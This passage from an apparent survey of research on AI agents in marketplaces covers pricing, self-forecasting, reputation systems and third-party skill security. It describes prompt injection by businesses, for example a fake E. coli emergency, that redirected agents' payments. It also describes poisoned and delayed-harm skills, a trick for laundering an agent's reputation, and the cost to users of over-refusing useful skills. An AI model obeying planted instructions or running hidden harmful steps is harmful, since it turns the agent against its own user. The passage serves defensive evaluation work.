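The same thing could happen to agents. Suppose a correct contract summary is worth $10 to a buyer. Half the agents on offer get it right 92% of the time and cost $8 to run, and the other half get it right 55% of the time and cost $3. (The success rates come from Mittal and the prices are invented.) A buyer who can't tell the agents apart gets $7.35 of value on average and won't pay more. The reliable agents can't cover their costs, so they leave the market or switch to a cheaper model, and the average summary is then worth $5.50. Buyers would have paid $8.50 for reliable work, but no seller could prove its work was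 reliable.

The problem grows when agents subcontract. In Mittal's example, one agent extracts obligations from a contract, another summarizes clauses for it, and a third resolves the cross-references. If each agent is right 85% of the time, and any one mistake makes the final answer wrong, the chain is right about 61% of the time (0.85³).

This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. If they run on similar models and all fail on the same contracts, the chain could be right up to 85% of the time. If no two of them fail on the same contract, it is right only 55% of the time. Shared failures make the chain right more often but make second opinions less useful, because the agent that checks the work tends to miss the same errors.

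The lemons argument is theoretical. Mittal's simulation of the collapse uses no language models, and Mittal set its success rates by hand. A collapse also requires that buyers can't check quality, but sometimes they can, by running tests on delivered code or trying out a new agent on a task with a known answer. Under Mittal's model, an agent does better by advertising honestly when passing such checks would cost it more than it would gain by overclaiming. This condition may be impossible to meet for work that is hard to check, such as legal summaries. A provider can also swap the model behind an agent after the agent has passed.

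### Can agents predict their own success?

Even an honest agent may not know how likely it is to succeed when a buyer asks. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gave six models descriptions of 93 software repairs and asked them to forecast, before each attempt, their chance of success and the number of tokens the attempt would take.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
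|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models differed much less in ability than in confidence. A buyer who believed the models' forecasts of their own success would strongly prefer Gemini 3 Pro Preview to GPT-5.2, although both solved the same share of tasks. The forecasts of token use were worse, and every model used more tokens than it predicted, from 1.5 times as many for GPT-5.2-pro to 31 times as many for Gemini.

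A model's forecasts can also be right on average without showing which tasks it will solve. To test for this, Fradkin and Krishnan compared each model's forecasts with a constant forecast, which used the model's overall success rate for every task. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than the constant one, with squared errors about 6% and 2% smaller.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. If p is the stated chance of success and failure costs a $2 penalty, the lowest price at which a model expects to break even is

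bid = [token cost + $2 × (1 − p)] / p.

A model wins the job if its bid is below a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Leaving out token costs, Gemini's average confidence gives a bid of about $0.15, which would win 85% of the time. GPT-5.2's gives $1.16, above every possible limit. Gemini actually won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Given their shared success rate, both models should have bid about $0.48, so Gemini bid too low and GPT-5.2 bid too high to win most jobs.

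Showing each model its own record raised the mean stated chance of success from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than repeating the overall success rate for every task, so the models had learned little about which individual tasks they could do.

In a live trial, the six models bid for 50 of the tasks and solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same harness. When Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the trial, the bidding market solved 23, and having a single model assign all the tasks solved 27. These differences are too small, and the results too variable, to show whether bidding helps. Choosing between models also had little to add. In a stronger harness, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks, and a perfect choice of model for every task would have solved 42.

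Current models would probably forecast better, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models predict their own success more accurately.

### Shopping among 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole purchase, from search to payment. Its two larger markets each have 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented and each represented by an agent. The businesses sell Mexican food in one market and contractors' services in the other.

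A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory of names and descriptions, then messages restaurants to ask about prices and amenities. The restaurants' agents reply and send offers, and the customer's agent pays for the one it chooses.

Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid and V is what the customer's need is worth, which they set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If the items usually cost $20, V is $40. A customer who pays $18 at the right restaurant gains $22, but one who pays $15 at a restaurant without live music loses $15, which is worse than buying nothing. The market's score, consumer welfare, is the sum over all customers.

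Agents built on six commercial models did better than two simple strategies, picking at random among businesses with the right items and picking the cheapest of them. Both strategies ignore amenities, which the agents could ask about. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best-matching businesses instead of letting it search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. These agents could evidently question a few good candidates and compare the answers.

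Agents did worse when choosing from longer lists. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that explored more did not get better results.

One likely reason is that agents usually didn't wait for a second offer. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The 60% figure is for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, and even then it accepted the third offer only 13% of the time. With a long list, an agent talks to more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer it receives is more likely to be bad.

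A business facing such customers would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. However, the acceptance rates don't show how much customers lost. An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, and waiting can waste time. A more informative test would make the later offers cheaper by a known amount and measure how much money agents give up by not waiting.

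The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. But the small model Qwen3-4B chose the last business listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% of the time for contractors.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether dishonest descriptions attract customers. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. In the strongest version, the business announced an emergency and said that a competitor had closed after an E. coli outbreak.

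Manipulation by a dishonest business had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged less than one payment to that business out of a possible three, though Gemini averaged 1.6 under the strongest prompt injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the open models.

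These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how current agents perform. They are more useful as a list of weaknesses to test for.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

People who let an agent bargain for them also have to judge its quality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well they do this when real goods are traded. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent had $100 to spend, and the agents haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

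Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus also got better prices for the same items, earning $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paying $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is 12% to 13% of the mean price of about $20. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

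The users didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Users who can't tell a better agent from a worse one, even afterwards, have no reason to pay for the better one. This is a worse problem than the one in the lemons argument, where buyers at least discover later that the car is bad. But the participants were volunteers from a single company trading cheap belongings, and people might examine the price of a house more carefully. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the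 instructions.

### One reputation or several?

Buyers who can't inspect quality often rely on a seller's record. The simplest record is a single score for each agent, which hides that an agent may be good at payments and bad at phone calls. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured how much a separate score for each type of task would help. They used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

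If a buyer sent every task to the agent with the best overall record, 48.8% of the tasks would succeed. Picking the best agent for each app would raise this to 54.2%. A buyer who knew in advance which agent would solve each task would reach 79.8%, so most of the possible gain depends on differences that per-app scores don't measure.

Some of the 5.4-point gain is probably luck, because Xia and Wang scored the best agent for each app on the same tasks they had used to pick it. With about 24 tasks per app, an agent can easily lead by chance. On a harder set of 380 tasks, using separate scores raised the average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.010, compared with 0.041 on the original set.

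Separate scores also leave less evidence behind each one. A buyer can make up for this by borrowing evidence from a related type of task:

estimate = (n × s + β × m × r) / (n + β × m).

Here the agent has tried this type of task n times with success rate s, and a related type m times with success rate r. The weight β sets how much the related evidence counts. Suppose an agent has succeeded in one of two phone tasks and in 20 of 24 payment tasks. With β at 0.1, its estimated success rate for phone tasks is (1 + 2) / (2 + 2.4), or 68%. In Xia and Wang's simulations, using evidence from the related task helped most when agents differed a lot, evidence was scarce and agents good at one task tended to be good at the other.

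It also lets an agent use trust earned on an easy task to be chosen for a hard one. If an agent has never tried a phone task, n is 0, β and m cancel out, and the estimate equals r. One successful note-taking task is enough to give it a perfect score on phone tasks. Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data, and the routing rule sent it the phone tasks even though it couldn't do them. The shortfall relative to choosing the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

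Limiting how many easy tasks count doesn't prevent the attack, because one easy task is enough. Lowering β doesn't help unless it reaches zero. Xia and Wang stopped the attack by refusing to borrow evidence for any agent that had never tried the target task.

An attacker can get around this rule by trying one phone task and failing. By the same formula, one failure and 24 perfect note-taking tasks give 2.4 / 3.4, or 71%, which may still be higher than an honest agent's score on a hard type of task. Requiring more direct attempts would make this trick harder, but it would also keep honest newcomers out for longer.

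### Discarding a bad reputation

A bad record is a weak punishment if an agent can abandon it and start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its record gets better and longer. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee or keep part of what clients have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and pay to re-enter the market.

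Suppose clients entrust an agent with $10,000 a month. It earns a 5% fee, or $500, and could steal 60%, or $6,000. A new identity costs $500, so stealing nets $5,500 at once. If the new identity earns nothing for T months and then recovers all the old business, the agent gives up $500 × (T + 1) in fees. Ignoring interest and the cost of doing the work, stealing pays if T is less than ten.

An agent with only $1,000 of business a month gets $100 by stealing, and profits only if the recovery takes less than a month. A good reputation therefore increases both what an agent can lose and what it can steal, and the agents that clients trust most may face the strongest temptation.

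Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the $10,000 example, a deposit of 30% of the business would cut the gain from stealing to $2,500. Stealing would then pay only if the recovery took less than four months. But a deposit ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable too.

These results assume an operator who calculates which choice is most profitable, so they don't show how often current AI agents would cheat. But the model's conditions are realistic. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents public identities and feedback records without tying them to a known person or company.

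New identities also make laundering easier. In Xia and Wang's experiment, a fresh identity that had completed only eight note-taking tasks won the phone work as easily as an agent that had completed 24. An operator could also run many identities at once, which is the deception that Agent Bazaar simulates.

### Do buyers learn whom to hire?

Much of this evidence comes from one-off choices. The customers in Bansal and colleagues' study had no earlier purchases to learn from, and Project Deal held a single round of trading. An agent that runs a business for a year hires repeatedly, so it could make a poor first choice and still do well if it learned from the result.

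There is much less evidence about this kind of learning. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents hired one another for 24 rounds. The agents ran on five small or inexpensive models, and each had one of five sets of specialist skills. An agent outsourcing a task received sealed bids and chose among them by price, written proposal and reputation. It then inspected the finished work without seeing its true score, and paid between 50% and 100% of the agreed price.

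The buyers recognized excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, their payments correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). They also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. These mistakes can mislead later buyers, because a contractor's reputation depends on how fully earlier buyers paid it.

Agents increasingly bought from and sold to the same partners, and those that had paid others more fully tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44). Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents used relationships and reputation to keep trade productive. This is plausible, but an agent can keep returning to a mediocre partner, and richer agents may pay in full because they can afford to.

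After subtracting computing costs, trading also produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as having every agent do its own work. Some of this gain would come from specialization even if buyers chose badly, since almost any bidder with the right skills would do better than an agent without them. Assigning each task to a random bidder would show how much the buyers' choices added.

When the agents in one variation could see each partner's model family, they traded much less with other families. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected, so more information about sellers doesn't help if buyers rely on the wrong part of it.

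Repeated trade doesn't always test the buyer. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, ran a 100-round job market with a public reputation for each type of task, but in the main experiments a fixed formula chose the workers. Apart from some random variation, it scored each bid as

reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4.

Under this rule, a bid at 55% of the client's budget beats one at 90% unless the more expensive agent's reputation is at least 39% higher. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the work, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. This is useful evidence about how agents sell their services, but we can learn little from it about how they would choose a worker.

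The clearest evidence about learning comes from E-Commerce Bench, where almost none of the models got better at avoiding fraudulent suppliers over the year. Those suppliers sold goods and followed fixed pricing rules, so agents might learn faster when hiring other agents, especially if they can check the work immediately.

A small test could measure directly how well an agent chooses among services. An evaluator could give the agent 50 similar jobs and three services that succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, without revealing the rates. Choosing at random would complete 35 jobs on average, and always using the best service would complete 45. A simple program that tried each service five times and then used only the best would complete about 42 if those trials identified it correctly. An agent that completed only about 35 would have learned almost nothing about which service to use. The evaluator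 could also make the best service worse halfway through, to see how long the agent took to switch.

### Judging services by whether customers return

Repeated dealings could also be used to score the services. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting services compete for simulated customers and measuring their market share and retention. Retention is the share of a customer's next requests that go to a service after the customer first tries it. If a customer tries a service and then uses it for six of the next ten requests, its retention for that customer is 60%.

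Kim and colleagues demonstrated the idea with seven models that answer factual questions. Ten simulated customers chose among the models and adjusted their preferences after each answer, based only on whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for 100 steps, and then the seventh joined for another 100. The table compares two models' shares of requests in the last 100 steps.

| Model | Score on the same questions in an ordinary test | Share if market share matched test scores | Actual share, present from the start | Actual share, joined halfway |
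|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Market share exaggerated Qwen3's lead because customers kept returning to the model that was right most often. Market share can therefore indicate which model is likely the best, but it is a poor measure of how much better that model is.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a late entrant has trouble gaining its expected share when one competitor already dominates. The DeepSeek result supports this only weakly, because the model did about as well when it joined late as when it was there from the start. Qwen3 lost much more by joining late, but part of that loss came from the time customers took to discover it. With only ten customers, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

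A bigger difficulty is that the simulated customers always learn whether an answer was correct. The people in Project Deal didn't notice that Haiku had got them worse prices, and they might well have used it again. Customers who can't see a service's mistakes may keep using it, so high retention may not mean that its answers are correct.

To validate such simulations, Kim and colleagues propose comparing the simulated rankings with real usage figures, and slowing a service down to check that its retention falls. Neither check would detect this problem, because real customers may also miss hidden errors, while delays are easy to notice. An evaluator could test for it by adding a service that gives persuasive wrong answers and varying how many of those answers customers are told are wrong. If the service kept its customers when they learned the truth about one answer in ten but lost them when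 they learned it about half, the evaluator would know roughly how often customers must learn the truth for retention to measure quality.

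## Can agents tell which third-party skills to trust?

When an agent loads a skill, it gets instructions for doing the work itself, whereas an agent that hires another agent gets back a piece of work that it can inspect before using. The main part of a skill is a file called SKILL.md, which explains in ordinary language how to do a kind of task. Many skills also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million listings in public collections, with instruction files typically about 1,200 tokens long.

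Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SkillProbe* that harnesses load skills in stages to save space in the context window. The model first sees only each skill's name and short description. If a description seems to fit the task, the model opens SKILL.md, and then any scripts or documents it needs. The agent therefore chooses among skills mainly by how their authors describe them.

Suppose an agent running an online shop needs to work out import duty. A customs service would return a figure, which the agent could compare with another quote. A customs skill would instead contain instructions on which table to consult and which script to run, and the script would have the same access to files and accounts as the agent. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes this as a chain of trust, in which users delegate authority to an agent and the skill's author influences how the agent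 uses it. A dishonest author can therefore make the agent harm its own user, a risk beyond the overcharging or poor work that an agent might get from a dishonest service provider.

*SkillTester* (2026) scores a skill's usefulness and safety separately. A harmful skill can do its advertised job well, which makes the harm harder to notice.

### Do skills help?

The latest version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, office work and natural science (the original had 86 tasks in 11 domains). Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. Li, Liu and colleagues ran each task three times with 18 combinations of model and harness, both without skills and with curated skills, and a program checked the results. The curated skills had to explain how to handle a class of problems without giving away the answer to the task.

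Curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. For three of these combinations, Li, Liu and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task.

| Model and harness | Success without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
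| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none at all. This was partly because some of the skills contained confidently stated errors. Agents also sometimes never found the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. *SoK* (2026) found that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average in the original version of the benchmark. The tasks and models have changed since then, so the larger loss doesn't mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

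Curated skills helped most with specialized procedures that a model is unlikely to know well. They added 28.8 points in natural science but 9.7 in mathematics. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while exhaustive documentation added less than one. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, because skill length varied from task to task.

Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had curated skills. In the logs, Li, Liu and colleagues found that some skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, some replaced a better method that the agent would otherwise have used, and some sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. But the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts, which could easily be chance. The evidence of harm was stronger in the original version, where success on one task fell by 39.3 points.

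The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than skills would produce on randomly chosen professional tasks, because the benchmark's maintainers rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The agents also received a few relevant skills for each task, whereas a user's agent may have to search for them.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made the search more realistic in steps, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of about 34,000 public skills. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

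| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, agent decides which to load | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

More than half of the original gain disappeared when distracting skills were present, even though the right skills were still available. The agent loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when they were the only ones available, and in 31% when they were mixed with others.

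With the curated skills removed, Kimi K2.5 scored 19.8%, compared with 21.8% with no skills at all, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 19.7%, compared with 20.5%. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. This is plausible, but each success rate comes from about 250 attempts, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence, and even Claude's three-point gain is uncertain. Skills not written for the task seem to have made little difference to any of the three models.

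The agents did better when they first tried out the skills they found and rewrote them for the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that supplies no skills of its own, searching for skills and rewriting them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### Do agents notice a harmful skill?

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tests whether agents can use skills without carrying out harmful steps hidden in them. In each of 91 malicious tasks, the user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a document, and the agent has a skill that does the job but also contains something harmful. Another 50 tasks use harmless skills that need similar access, to check whether an agent stays safe simply by refusing to use skills. All tasks run in a sandbox with fake credentials.

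An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment, such as the agent never opening the harmful file or giving up on the task because a script crashed. Zhuang and colleagues therefore define in advance what evidence would show that each attack succeeded, then examine the full log of the run. They count an attack as blocked only if the agent reached the harmful content and explicitly refused, stopped or contained it. They use separate categories for inconclusive runs and for runs in which the attack never started or left no evidence.

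They ran models in a minimal loop and in fuller harnesses. The table combines attacks that never started with those that left no evidence.

| Model | Harness | Attack succeeded | Attack blocked | Never started or no evidence | Inconclusive | Harmless tasks refused (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
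| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5.4-mini in the minimal loop blocked none of the 91 attacks, but it would seem to have resisted 48 of them if the benchmark reported only successful attacks. Most of Haiku's runs in the minimal loop were inconclusive, but on successful attacks alone it would look safer than Sonnet in Claude Code, with 27 to Sonnet's 33.

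Sonnet blocked 30 attacks in the minimal loop and 56 in Claude Code, but the number of successful attacks nearly doubled as well. Of the attacks that either succeeded or were blocked, Sonnet blocked 64% in the minimal loop and 63% in Claude Code. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the increase in blocked attacks as more active defense, but the fuller harness seems to have led the agent to reach more of the harmful content without making it much better at recognizing it.

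Sonnet was the only tested model that blocked a large share of the attacks. Agents generally did worst when the harmful step looked like routine setup or a connection to another service. The tested models are older than the current leaders, which may do better. The benchmark also includes two models run in the OpenClaw harness, but their counts add up to 100 instead of 91, and Zhuang and colleagues consider those runs unreliable.

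### What audits of public collections have found

Guo and colleagues cite an audit of 31,132 public skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. Skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that a later study of 98,380 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%.

These figures measure different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, and its author may have made a mistake, whereas a malicious skill is one its author designed to do harm. Some of the behavior counted in the first audit could be deliberate, but its 26.1% figure is not the share of authors who are attackers.

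Many vulnerabilities are also hard to exploit in practice. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a large public marketplace. Among skills whose outside software could be identified, 49.6% used a version with a known security flaw. But an agent's input could reach the flaw in only 3.0% of those skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were much rarer, with 315 confirmed cases, but 21 of the 22 tested in a sandbox were exploitable.

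Li, Guo and colleagues then had an agent use 200 of the flagged skills while it read outside content containing planted instructions. The agent carried out those instructions in 48.5% of cases, but a flaw in the skill itself was responsible in only 5.0%. In nearly all the others, the damage happened before the skill started, because of how the agent ran commands, so repairing the skill would not have prevented it.

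Automatic scanners disagree about which skills are dangerous. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the scanners' warnings. The scanners on one marketplace flagged 46.8% of its skills, while those on another flagged 6.0%. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills, at least one flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

Scanners raise false alarms partly because useful skills often need sensitive access. A backup skill, for example, has to read a lot of files and send copies elsewhere. A scanner that sees only the skill may mistake this for theft, but the documentation and code in the surrounding project's repository can make the purpose clear. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and checked each one against the GitHub repository that contained it. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

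This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but more than 0.52% of the flagged skills may have been harmful. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a case as suspicious if the skill matched its repository and the repository looked suspicious, so they could miss a harmful skill in a respectable project. They also left out ClawHub, because its skills had no repository to compare. *SKILLLITE* cites a report of more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly a fifth of the marketplace at the time.

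Scanners miss harmful skills too. The best existing scanner Zhuang and colleagues tried flagged 50 of their 91 malicious skill packages and 4 of the 50 harmless ones. Their own AI reviewer flagged 80 of the malicious packages and 2 of the harmless ones, but it may have had an advantage because the same team designed the attacks.

A skill's popularity, a crude form of reputation, doesn't help much in judging whether to trust it. Holzbauer and colleagues found that on one marketplace, scanners flagged 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installations and 19% of skills overall. Guo and colleagues found that over 90% of popular skills failed their audit, though an audit that nearly every skill fails is little help to users choosing between them.

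### The cost of refusing too much

An agent that rejects every skill avoids the harmful ones but loses the benefit of the useful ones. How cautious it should be depends on how common harmful skills are. Suppose, as an invented example, that a useful skill is worth $10 to the user and a harmful one costs $500. A lenient agent refuses 60% of harmful skills and 1% of useful ones, while a cautious agent refuses 90% of harmful skills and 20% of useful ones. The table shows how much each agent loses over 1,000 skills from accepting harmful skills and from refusing useful ones.

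| Harmful skills per 1,000 | Lenient agent's loss | Cautious agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $2,096 |
| 20 | $4,098 | $2,960 |

The lenient agent does better when two skills in 1,000 are harmful, and the cautious agent does better when 20 are. They perform equally well when about one skill in 80 is harmful. Confirmed malicious skills were much rarer than that in the study of 98,380 skills and much more common in the ClawHub incident, so an agent may need to be more careful with some sources than with others. Even when 20 skills in 1,000 are harmful, over 90% of the cautious agent's refusals are of harmless skills, and a user who sees so many mistaken refusals may start to override the agent.

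Agents can sometimes resist attacks without refusing many harmless tasks. Sonnet in Claude Code blocked 56 attacks and refused none of AgentTrap's 50 harmless tasks, though that is too few tasks to rule out a refusal rate of a few percent. *SkillShield* (2026) gave six models security instructions and 731 harmless programming tasks. In 32 of 36 setups, the models refused fewer than 1% of the tasks. In the worst setup, a Qwen3 model refused 16.3% because its instructions warned against broad signs of danger that also appeared in harmless tasks.

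An agent that correctly rejects a poisoned skill may fail its task, because it also loses the parts of the skill it needed. In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, the model that refused most often, completed 61.4% of its tasks with clean skills but 47.6% with poisoned ones. Most of the other models completed about as many tasks with poisoned skills as with clean ones, so their users might have had no reason to suspect anything.

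### Skills that change after an agent adopts them

Most of these tests check a skill once, but an agent that runs a business for a year would use the same skill many times. The skill's author could release a harmful update, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a revised skill can keep the approval a user gave to the earlier version. Someone else could also take over the skill's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have registered. They reserved the names and warned the marketplaces.

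SkillHarm tests a short version of this problem. It has 687 immediate attacks and 192 delayed ones, in which the skill does not harm the user in the first session but alters itself so that it causes harm when the agent uses it again. The delay made agents much less likely to refuse. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly refused 25.3% of the immediate attacks but only 2.1% of the delayed ones. For Opus 4.7, the rates were 37.8% and 14.1%.

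Delayed attacks also succeeded less often, partly because the agent happened to use the affected file less often. With Opus, 27.4% of immediate attacks and 9.4% of delayed ones succeeded, but when Opus used the affected file, the rates were 41.3% and 41.5%. The delayed attacks used only 12 pairs of tasks and one way of altering the skill, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of change.

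A skill written in good faith can also become wrong over time. Suppose the import-duty skill was correct when the shop adopted it, but the duty then rises from 10% to 25% and the skill still uses the old rate. The shop would charge customers $15 too little on each $100 order. At ten orders a day, it would lose $9,000 in 60 days without seeing an error message.

In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked 49 real skills and found that at least 22 relied on something that had since changed, such as a web address or a software version. Checking every address and version number in a skill produces many false alarms, because some appear only in comments or examples, so their monitoring tool, SkillGuard, first works out which ones the skill depends on. It raised no false alarms in 599 test cases where nothing important had changed. Among the 49 real skills, it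 flagged 14, all of them outdated, but missed ten other outdated skills.

Agents also have trouble updating a skill when they know that something has changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six agents a set of skills and the official code changes for each of 105 software releases that had made part of the skills outdated. The score combines the share of outdated lines that the agent fixed with the share of its edits that were needed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 69.7%, and the weakest model scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 fixed 74.6% of the outdated lines, more than any other model, but nearly half of the lines it changed were not listed as outdated. In ordinary use, an agent would first have to notice that its skill was out of date.

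*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests agents on a sequence of tasks, but the agents use skills they wrote themselves, so they don't have to decide whether to trust a supplier. None of these evaluations runs an agent for months while third-party skills change.

An evaluator could run such a test on four copies of a saved Business Arena run that all start with the same working import-duty skill. In the first copy, the skill would stay correct. In the second, a tariff increase would make it outdated, and in the third, an update would make it harmful. The fourth would receive a harmless update, to catch agents that abandon a skill whenever it changes. The evaluator could record how long each agent kept using a bad skill, how much money it lost, and whether it continued to use the good ones.

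## How much of a score is due to chance or to the test setup?

Chance can affect the score at many points in a long run, because each decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. The setup also affects the score, including the harness, the number of runs and how the software handles technical faults. Amar (2026) encountered both problems in a small supply-chain experiment and published the details, including the runs that went wrong, in *MANGO Arena*.

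### A supply chain with a fire

MANGO is a classroom game about planning a factory's production. In Amar's version, four companies are linked, and a separate agent runs each one. A supplier makes goods and sells them to a factory, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a retailer. Customers want 12 units per period, give or take 3. An order normally takes three periods to arrive, and a company loses any sale it can't fill at once. Each company starts with $2,500 and 24 units, can't borrow, and pays $1 per period for each unit in storage. A game lasts 12 periods.

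Amar used three seeds for customer demand and played each with and without a fire in period 5 that destroys the supplier's stock and halts its production for three periods. This gave six games and 288 decisions per model. Two programs served as reference policies. The pass-through program orders what its own customer ordered. The base-stock program, a textbook method, estimates demand and orders enough to bring stock up to a target.

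The table gives the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, averaged over the seeds. Ratios that rise from the retailer to the supplier indicate a bullwhip effect.

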